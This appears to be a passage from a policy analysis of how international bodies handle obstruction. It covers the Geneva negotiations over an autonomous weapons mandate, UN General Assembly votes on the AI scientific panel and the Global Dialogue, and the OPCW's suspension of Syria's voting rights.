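| Before the conference | A "draft protocol" by 2028 | The talks would aim at a binding text |
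| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | The experts might simply repeat their 2023 task |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" | The text would be binding but might add few new rules |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol" | A binding text becomes only the expected result |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption disappears |
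| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | The legal form is open, but the text must contain limits |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The required limits disappear too |

Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, and he openly criticizes Russia and the United States in his account. But other reports confirm the most important change. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

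The procedural disputes also kept the conference from formally reviewing how states were carrying out the convention and its existing protocols, which was one of its main jobs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said she was disappointed.

### What the mandate commits states to

The states have agreed to a new mandate under which the experts are to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028. It should cover how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

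They have not agreed to any of the following:

- **Finishing the instrument.** The experts work by consensus and may never agree on a text.
- **Making it binding.** The experts only recommend a legal form, and they could recommend voluntary guidelines.
- **Banning or restricting any weapon.** The reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared overnight. Thöni said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under existing law and which they can regulate, but the mandate does not require either result.
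- **Adopting a protocol.** Even if the experts recommend one, a later CCW meeting would have to adopt it by consensus.

A state that opposes the instrument can therefore block the text, then the recommendation and finally the adoption. If a protocol passes all three stages, the state can still refuse to join it.

The mandate is nevertheless an improvement on the one from 2023, because the experts now have to produce an instrument rather than formulate elements of one. Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, said states had missed an opportunity.

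The CCW's mandate specifies only an instrument, not a convention, and that probably matters more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate". In 2019, the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee went on to write a treaty. Russia's resistance to "negotiate" still made sense as a way to avoid implying that a treaty was coming.

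### Russia, the United States and the states behind them

Russia and the United States wanted similar results. Both voted against the October resolution, and both had said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines to a treaty. Løvold also accused both of weakening the experts' report in September. The United States has a clear interest in keeping its options open. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, it promises to dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

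The United States and Russia behaved differently at the conference. The United States proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument. The majority disliked the plan, but it was specific enough for other governments to evaluate and try to improve. Russia blocked the agenda, demanded unrelated edits and held out longest over the word "negotiate".

On Friday night, an unnamed diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was still actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, another machine-edited summary, included the remark without naming the delegation, but the context points to Russia. If the diplomat was right, the United States was by then willing to accept some form of negotiations. The draft had already become much weaker, though, so this wouldn't show that the United States was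 willing to accept binding rules.

Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, objected to putting all the blame on Russia. "Nobody's innocent," he told journalists, suggesting that other countries were behind it. Brazil had helped propose the negotiations that Russia was blocking, so Meyer had no obvious reason to excuse Moscow.

His suspicion is plausible because under consensus one objection is enough to block a proposal. Once Russia has objected, a government that privately agrees with it can keep quiet, get the same result and avoid the criticism. The number of states that object publicly is therefore only a minimum for the number of opponents. China's position is particularly hard to read. It abstained in October, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its policy as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

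This makes it hard to say what would have happened if Russia had not objected. The United States and Israel had also voted against negotiations in October, and either could have blocked them in November. As long as Russia objected, the majority could not tell whether the other two would give way rather than take the blame alone, or object openly for the first time that week.

### Bad faith or hard interest?

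Russia gave few public reasons for its position. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. States that oppose new rules generally argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Campaigners suggested that Russia objected to observers because it wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

Some of the evidence does point to bad faith. Russia promised constructive support on the same day that it prevented the conference from starting. Its demands for edits to unrelated passages are hard to explain except as a way to use up time. The claim about missing instructions is also an unconvincing excuse. The ambassador may truly have had no authority to agree, but Moscow had ample time to give it to him if it wanted a deal, because Schialer had released his draft mandate on 23 October, four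 weeks before the last day of the conference.

But bad faith requires concealment, and Russia hardly concealed its aim. It had voted against negotiations less than three weeks earlier and had opposed binding rules at the previous review conference. The other governments knew what Russia wanted and predicted how it would begin. Russia's promise of constructive support was a standard diplomatic courtesy, and probably nobody in the room relied on it.

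Russia also has a clear interest in avoiding limits. It is fighting a war in which both sides use AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack, as Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes. A protocol could not bind Russia without its consent, but other countries might refuse to supply parts for banned weapons, and Russia would face more condemnation for using those weapons. These would be real losses for Russia, even if most other governments thought its interest in avoiding them deserved no protection.

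Russia's acceptance of the final text is consistent with both the hard-interest explanation and bad faith. A state determined to destroy the process could have rejected every draft and left the experts without a new mandate. Russia accepted a weak mandate, which suggests that it was bargaining over terms. Yet a weak process might serve a state acting in bad faith better than none, because it gives the majority a reason to stay in a body where Russia has a veto. The talks in 2027 and 2028 will provide better evidence. Proposing its own text and accepting compromises on it would support the hard-interest explanation, while reopening the dispute over observers at each meeting and offering nothing would support the case for bad faith.

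On present evidence, hard interest is the more likely explanation for Russia's opposition to a treaty. Its procedural tactics were obstructive, but they served an aim it had openly declared.

The majority's response was poorly suited to either kind of opponent. Løvold describes repeated concessions, all in the wording of the mandate. In the five-country model, A could compensate B with money or software and still release the system, but in Geneva each concession weakened the treaty the majority was seeking. The majority also had little leverage, because Russia was comfortable with the default.

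France sought a compromise that combined binding and non-binding provisions. A better version might protect uses that matter to the military powers, such as automatic defence against incoming missiles, in exchange for firm limits on weapons that target people. Russia might refuse that too, but other states would learn more from that refusal than from a dispute over a verb.

### A treaty without the blockers

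The other possibility is to write a treaty outside the CCW, as states have already done twice after failing to get what they wanted there.

The first case was anti-personnel landmines. In 1996, the members of the CCW tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately. The final talks took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out when it did not get them. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

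The treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. After the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban, Norway started a separate process. Governments adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December.

The negotiators of these treaties got around the veto by moving to a venue where they could vote if they had to, and where governments that opposed a ban could not stop the others. Nobody had to prove bad faith, because the move took the veto away from saboteurs while still letting honest opponents stay out.

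After the failure in November, Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. Some former military officials also think states should prepare for a process outside the UN framework, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. About 100 countries favour binding rules, so such a process could begin with roughly as much support as the two earlier treaties had when they opened for signature.

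The main objection to a separate treaty on autonomous weapons is that the countries that matter most would not join. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed outside both the landmine and the cluster munition treaties. Several of them, including the leading developers of autonomous weapons, would probably stay outside this one too. The treaty would then mostly bind governments that had no such weapons or were already willing to give them up.

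Supporters can reply that a ban also affects states that never sign it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Many other countries stopped producing and exporting them. A widely accepted ban makes a weapon more embarrassing to use and leaves it with fewer buyers.

The record since 2022 is less encouraging. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. A ban that the main military powers have not joined is therefore weakest where its members feel threatened by one of those powers.

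Such a treaty would be even harder to uphold for autonomous weapons. Most armies could manage without landmines, but a country may be unwilling to give up autonomous drones if its enemy has thousands of them. Violations would also be harder to prove. A mine remains in the ground as evidence, while a drone with a human operator may look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update could turn one into the other. Public information often does not show how much control a person had over an attack.

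A separate treaty could still be useful. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations. A hundred countries could ban the manufacture and sale of these weapons at home, share information about smuggling and refuse to export specialised parts. These measures don't need Russia's signature, but they would be less effective without the cooperation of China, which makes many of the world's drones and their components.

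Campaigners have been asking for a separate process since at least 2021, when ministers from Austria and New Zealand were also calling for new international law. Most supporters stayed with the CCW anyway, which suggests they place a high value on the main producers taking part. Staying also weakens their threat to leave. Russia has little reason to offer more if it expects them to return for the next meeting, and the new mandate gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait until 2028.

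The threat would be more credible if they began a parallel process now and kept attending the CCW. The history of cluster munitions gives this approach some support. With the separate treaty already in force, the United States and other military powers sought a weaker protocol in the CCW. In 2011 about fifty governments refused to accept it, and this time the supporters of a ban used the consensus rule to block. They could let the talks fail because they already had a treaty they preferred.

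Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no such fallback yet. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots suggested starting negotiations in the General Assembly if the CCW failed. A majority there could open treaty talks over Russia's objection.

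## UN General Assembly votes on AI, where a majority decides

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Each of the 193 members has one vote, and an ordinary resolution passes if more members vote for it than against it. Abstentions don't count. Between August 2025 and November 2026, governments made three decisions there about the same two AI bodies.

One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who are to publish a yearly report on research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a recurring meeting where governments and other interested groups discuss policy. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Neither body can make binding rules.

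| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly sets up both bodies | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the panel's members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 November 2026 | A committee of the Assembly approves a Russian draft on both bodies | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 |

### Agreement in the shadow of a vote

The Assembly's first decisions on AI were not controversial. In March 2024 it adopted without a vote an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on access to AI for poorer countries, which the United States supported, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial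 Intelligence*. In September 2024 governments agreed in principle to create the panel and the Dialogue, and Costa Rica and Spain later led negotiations on how both would work.

One issue was who would choose the experts. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, published by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes an early draft that would have created a "Plenary on AI" as a new branch of the Assembly. The Plenary would have met twice a year, discussed the panel's work and elected ten members of the committee that appointed the experts. Any bloc with a majority in the Plenary would have had a regular way to influence the panel. Under the final arrangement, the UN Secretary-General recommends all 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them. This makes the panel harder to capture through votes, but it gives the Secretary-General the power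 Tsebelis attributed to anyone who can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

The negotiators also narrowed the plan to keep everyone's support. In the third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), they wrote only that the resolution focused on non-military AI. In the fourth, they also limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, they replaced a request for the Assembly's president to appoint diplomats to lead consultations on a further AI governance resolution.

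Chan Valverde (2025), the Costa Rican ambassador, and her Spanish colleague sent out this fourth revision on 17 July 2025 under a *silence procedure*, meaning that the text would count as agreed unless a member objected by 1 p.m. the next day. This resembles the consensus rule in the autonomous weapons talks, but an objector has much less power in the Assembly because the text's supporters can respond by calling a vote. A government that expects to lose that vote has reason to settle for changes in the wording.

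The Assembly adopted the AI resolution on 26 August without any state asking for a vote. That same morning, the United States called a vote on a resolution about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both decisions. Since the United States was willing to stand alone on the cooperation resolution, it probably let the AI resolution pass deliberately.

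### The United States against the panel

Less than six months later, the United States did ask for a vote, on the list of 40 experts. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, according to AP. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Under a consensus rule, the American objection alone would have left the panel without members.

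The Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he had selected the experts from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The list included two Americans and two Chinese. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia, saying he had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov without also voting against the other 39 experts, and it abstained.

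If Ukraine's allegation is correct, Neznamov's appointment could be a way to capture the panel. One expert out of 40 would have little influence if the panel settles disagreements by a vote, but much more if every expert had to approve each sentence. After the vote, the British representative urged the experts to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, he considered trust in the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy. His request probably matters more for that independence than who employs Neznamov.

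### A Russian resolution divides the committee

On 24 November 2026, three days after Russia accepted the weakened mandate on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian resolution. All UN members can vote in this committee, which handles economic and financial questions. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the 13-paragraph text.

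Its title presents it as support for the panel and the Dialogue. The sponsors wanted to affirm the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. According to Vedomosti, another Russian newspaper, they also wanted developing countries to have more access to the technology and said a handful of companies and states must not monopolise it. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Qatar were among the 79 countries that voted in favour.

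Sources disagree on the date of the vote and the number of abstentions, though the difference in abstentions does not change the result. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) dates the vote to 25 November, but the article appeared shortly after 5 a.m. New York time that day, so the committee must have voted the day before. Russia's UN mission also gave the date as 24 November, according to the news site 72news. The Russian reports give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gives 47, but it lists the same number for a trade resolution in that article and may have confused the two.

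The opponents gave different reasons:

- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
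- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that there was no consensus.

Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in making, using and governing AI. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, dismissed the objections as pretexts for delay and said the real dispute was over technology sharing and development aid, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

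Russia's reply doesn't really answer the EU, because a resolution can influence another process without duplicating it. If a majority has already endorsed principles, diplomats will cite them when the other talks begin. Mexico seems to have had a similar worry. It voted yes but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

The British objection is weaker, because a government that votes no can't treat the resulting lack of consensus as an independent reason for its vote. Still, the division was unusually deep. A year earlier, the same committee had approved a resolution on information technology and development by 174 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). A vice-chair of the committee was the main sponsor of that resolution, whereas Russia and four partners sponsored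 the AI draft. This difference probably explains some of the 57 votes against the AI draft, though the topics differ too.

Chumakov may be partly right about technology sharing. Earlier in the session, the British deputy ambassador had said that developing countries should benefit from new technologies "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms" (Foster, *By advancing investment, resilience and reform, we can expand opportunity*). Countries whose companies own the technology want to decide whom to share it with and at what price, while countries without it want a stronger claim to it. Both sides can be honest about this conflict. But it doesn't make the EU's procedural complaint a pretext, since a government can dislike both a text's content and the way its sponsors introduced it.

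The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December 2026. The same countries vote there, so it will probably pass.

### Whether Russia captured the agenda

Russia was arguably trying to use the two bodies for its own purposes. With four friendly governments, it wrote a resolution about an existing project that most governments supported, and put it to a vote even though many of the project's original supporters objected. If the resolution returns every year, its sponsors could add a little more each time about what the panel should study. Russia would also gain from anything that reduced the American lead in AI, whether or not it helped poorer countries.

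But 74 of the 79 countries in favour had not sponsored the draft, and many of them had their own reasons to support it. India and Brazil have long wanted more access to foreign technology. The vote count doesn't show whether aid or pressure influenced any of them, but large democracies with independent foreign policies are unlikely to have voted yes just to please Russia. The resolution also gave Russia no control over the panel's members, staff or money. Any other government can propose a different text next year.

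Developing countries did not vote as a bloc either. The Group of 77 and China, their main alliance at the UN, claims in its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) to represent two thirds of the world's nations. If all its members had voted yes, the draft would have received well over 120 votes. Zambia, which apparently wanted practical help more than another statement of support, abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take part in the second Global Dialogue.

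On balance, this was ordinary majority politics, though Russia used the agenda somewhat opportunistically. An attempt to give the sponsors a say over the panel's membership or conclusions would be evidence of capture. In Geneva, Russia had used the consensus rule to hold up a majority, and within days it accused an outvoted minority in New York of delaying important decisions. That reversal is not evidence of capture, because governments usually defend whichever rule lets them win.

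However, the vote shows that abstentions make the majority rule easier to capture, because they lower the number of votes needed to win. If every UN member votes, a majority takes 97 votes. By the test from the five-country model, cooperating members would then be a majority of any winning coalition as long as there were no more than 48 saboteurs. If 57 countries vote no, 58 yes votes are enough when all other members abstain or are absent, and the limit falls to 28 saboteurs. If 23 of the abstaining countries had voted no, the Russian draft would have failed.

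A two-thirds rule would also have stopped it. The Assembly requires two thirds on questions that the UN Charter treats as important, such as admitting new members. Russia won 79 votes, which was 58% of those cast and 12 short of the 91 it would have needed. The Assembly could still have appointed the panel over American opposition, because that vote was 117 to 2. For decisions about how a scientific body works, two thirds would have been a better threshold than a bare majority.

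### Overreach and authoritarian influence

In February, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, had called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the selection of experts lacked transparency and that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

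The legal part of this argument is weak. The UN Charter lists cooperation on economic and social problems among the organisation's purposes, and the United States itself led the Assembly's first resolution on AI. A panel that summarises research doesn't regulate anyone. American diplomats seem more worried about what could follow from such a panel. When they voted against a 2025 resolution on military AI, they warned that it could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

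The political part is stronger. The United States has the leading AI companies, so it would bear much of the burden of any strict international rules, yet it has one vote out of 193. Buchanan and Tullock thought a member in this kind of position could reasonably insist on something close to a veto. The Russian draft also gives Lovelace's warning some support. Nine months after she spoke, the draft, whose sponsors included Russia, Belarus and North Korea, passed despite objections from the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan.

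However, that text's clause on human rights resembles the one in the American-led resolution of 2024, which also covered the whole life of an AI system. The text isn't a plan for a surveillance state. Because the resolution isn't binding, a government that ignores human rights at home loses little by endorsing such a clause, and the United States lost little by being outvoted.

Voting against the whole panel also makes authoritarian influence more likely, because it leaves others to shape the panel's work. European governments shared some of the American concerns, but they voted for the experts and then pressed for scientific independence. That was probably the better way to protect the panel. It would be a poor strategy only if the panel were likely to gain real powers, and none of the three decisions gave it any.

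### What a majority cannot obtain

The United States could not stop the panel because the Assembly decides by majority vote. But the Assembly's resolutions are generally only recommendations, so the vote gave the majority no power over American companies. The October vote on autonomous weapons had the same limitation.

The panel can summarise published research without anyone's permission. It would learn more if AI companies shared unpublished results of their safety tests, but the Assembly can't order them to. Access to technology depends even more on the countries that voted no. According to a UN envoy cited by Mills, researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 of the specialised chips used for AI. The majority asked for wider access but had little to offer the countries whose companies design and sell the chips.

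The Assembly has few ways to penalise a member that ignores its recommendations. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote once its unpaid dues reach two years' worth of contributions, but no similar rule applies to countries that disregard a recommendation.

### A competing organisation led by China

China has supported the UN bodies while building its own organisation. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, with 29 signatory countries, most of them low- and middle-income. These details come from Mills, writing for a small AI news site, so they deserve some caution. The organisation emphasises technology transfer and development, which many developing countries also sought in the Assembly.

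There is demand for China's new organisation. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. China also has its own AI companies, models and engineers, so it can offer its partners things that a UN resolution can't. Setting up the organisation is a form of forum shifting, although nobody had blocked China at the UN, where it voted with the majority on both the panel and the Russian draft.

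The organisation gives China an alternative if the UN becomes less useful to it. The United States' alternative is to work with "like-minded nations", as Lovelace said it would. The two governments had taken opposite positions at the Security Council in September 2026, according to the Russian technology site CNews. The American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation. He said the opposing view helped some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly. Each position suits the country's own interests, because the United States leads in AI and has more to lose from shared control, while China is trying to catch up and has more to gain.

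China's control over the new organisation depends on the voting rules, which Mills does not describe. If all 29 signatories join and have one vote each, 15 votes make a majority, and China would have to persuade its partners. If votes depend on financial contributions, as at the IMF, and China pays for most of the organisation, China could decide alone. Poorer members would then have less say than they do in the General Assembly, though they might get more technology.

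## Syria in the chemical weapons treaty: suspending a member's vote

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can penalise members that break its rules, unlike the UN General Assembly, which has no penalty for members that ignore its recommendations. The OPCW's 193 members are the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons and provides for inspections. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation. Syria had used the nerve agent sarin while it was a member, and its ally Russia had vetoed the renewal of the UN investigation that blamed Syria.

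The Convention divides decisions between the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all members and meets every year, and the Executive Council, whose 41 members are elected by the Conference. The Council oversees the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors. No member has a veto in either body, but members should seek consensus before they vote. If they can't reach it, a substantive decision in the Conference needs two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In the Council it needs two thirds of all members, or 28, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

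### A false declaration

In August 2013, a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,000 people, and Western governments threatened military strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, President Bashar al-Assad's government then agreed to join the Convention and give up its arsenal, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). A government that joins a treaty to avoid military strikes has a motive to comply only as far as inspectors can check.

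Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation destroyed them, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to a progress report by OPCW (2026). But they kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and in February 2026, OPCW (2026) still did not consider it accurate and complete.

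Gaps in a declaration are weak evidence of bad faith, because a government fighting a civil war may lose track of some of its weapons. Later sarin attacks by its air force are much stronger evidence. Sarin has no ordinary civilian use, so a state that drops it after supposedly surrendering its whole stock must have hidden some or made more. Chlorine attacks also break the treaty, but they are weaker evidence of hidden stocks, since countries may lawfully keep chlorine for purposes such as treating water.

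### Russia's vetoes in the Security Council

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria was responsible for establishing whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council therefore set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together, to identify the perpetrators. Its investigators held Syria's armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks, according to the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018).

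The investigators needed the Security Council to renew their mandate by November 2017. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before the investigators published their findings on Khan Shaykhun, and said the Council should see the report first. It then vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a 30-day extension the following day. At least eleven of the Council's fifteen members supported each draft. Russia criticised the investigators' methods and offered to renew the mandate on different terms, but few governments accepted those terms, and the investigation ended.

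Russia's wish to read the report before extending the investigators' mandate was reasonable. But after the report blamed Syria, its ally, Russia refused even 30 more days for negotiations, which suggests that it mainly wanted to stop the investigation. Syria had no seat on the Security Council, but Russia's veto protected it as well as a Syrian veto would have.

### Moving the investigation to the OPCW

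Eleven governments, including the United Kingdom, France and the United States, asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where Russia had one vote like every other member. This was forum shifting, because it moved the issue to an organization that had helped run the original investigation.

The session opened in The Hague on 26 June 2018 with a dispute over the agenda. States adopted the agenda by 98 votes to 9, with Russia, China, Iran, Syria and five others voting against, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018). The vote allowed the session to proceed, whereas Russia's later objection at the Geneva weapons conference stopped proceedings for days because that conference needed consensus to adopt an agenda.

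The United Kingdom proposed that OPCW staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. They would cover cases where the fact-finding mission had found that a chemical weapon was used or probably used, and which the joint investigation had not already reported on. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, but none got more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British proposal passed.

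According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The opponents included India, South Africa and the Philippines, so not all were close allies of Syria. In *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018), published by its embassy in the Netherlands, India said it was attending in order to strengthen the Convention.

According to The Moscow Times (2018), Russia and its allies tried again that November but lost a vote on limiting the new powers. They also challenged the OPCW's budget, which members usually adopt by consensus.

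| Conference vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018: let staff identify perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 |
| November 2018: limit that power | 30 | 82 | – | 75 |
| April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 |

The 2018 proposal and the 2021 suspension passed only because abstentions did not count as votes cast. If abstentions had counted, the proposal would have needed 88 votes and the suspension 91. The same practice helped Russia pass its draft on AI in the General Assembly with only 79 votes. The founders of an AI scheme therefore need to decide how to count abstentions when they set the quota.

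### From evidence to suspension

In April 2020, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team published its first report, which covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian jets twice dropped sarin bombs and that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital. The three attacks affected at least 106 people, according to figures in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021).

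Members could not suspend Syria's rights on the strength of this report alone. Article XII(2) of the Convention first requires the Council to ask the offender to put things right by a deadline. The Conference may then restrict or suspend its rights on the Council's recommendation. The procedure took a little over nine months:

1. On 9 July 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the questions about its original declaration. It also decided in advance to recommend action if Syria failed.
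2. On 14 October, the Director-General reported that Syria had not completed any of these measures.
3. On 12 April 2021, the investigators published a second report. It blamed the Syrian air force for dropping chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018, according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*.
4. On 21 April, the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights, with 34 abstentions, as the German broadcaster DW reported.

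France led the proposal with the support of 46 states. Syria was the first member to lose its rights since the OPCW began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). It could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold any office.

Syria remained a member because the Convention does not allow expulsion. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it still had to declare its weapons and admit inspectors. This is a sensible way to treat an offender whose weapons are the main danger, because expulsion would have released Syria from the obligations the other members most wanted it to keep.

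The procedure also tests for bad faith better than a debate about motives would. The investigation established what Syria had done, and the deadline gave it a chance to correct an honest mistake, so the Council did not have to prove what Assad intended when he signed the treaty. With 87 votes in favour of suspension, Syria would have needed 44 against to block it, whereas Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a single innocent party prevent a collective response to a breach.

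But more than four years passed between the Ltamenah attacks and the suspension, and much of the delay came from having to replace the investigation that Russia had ended. A treaty on AI could avoid that delay by giving its inspectors the power to name offenders from the beginning.

### Were the findings political?

Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry and later ambassador to the UN, called the Council's 2020 decision "politically motivated" and the investigation flawed, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*. Russia also accused OPCW staff of working for a political purpose. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, still claimed to have "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad's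 government.

Western governments had political reasons to blame Assad, so his allies could reasonably ask for independent evidence. But the joint investigation had also blamed the Islamic State, Assad's enemy, which is hard to explain if its only purpose was to condemn him. After Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors could visit sites that he had kept closed. In May 2026 they found dozens of bombs and rockets that his government had never declared.

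In the Security Council meeting transcribed in the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the American representative said some of the discovered munitions were empty M4000 bombs. The investigators had named this model in 2020 as the one that carried sarin to Ltamenah. The find confirms inspectors' long-standing suspicion that Syria had hidden part of its programme, though it doesn't prove who dropped any particular bomb. The new government benefits politically from its predecessor's guilt, but inspectors examined the weapons themselves.

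Other critics said that the OPCW had exceeded its powers, because nothing in the Convention explicitly authorises it to name perpetrators. The OPCW's supporters relied on more general provisions that let the Conference review compliance and that require the staff to report doubts about it. Their reading was probably better, because the Convention forbids every member to use chemical weapons, and nobody can check whether members obey without finding out who used them.

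The UN recorded in 2021 that Russia also complained that the suspension broke with the organisation's long-standing practice of consensus. Members are supposed to seek consensus, but the Convention lets them vote when they can't reach it, so Syria could not block its own suspension.

### Russia loses its seat

In November 2023, Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council for the first time. Four countries competed for three eastern European seats, and Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine won them. Russia received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It also lost in 2024 and 2025. On 24 November 2026, the day a UN committee approved its draft on AI in New York, it received only 46 votes in The Hague, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, 2026).

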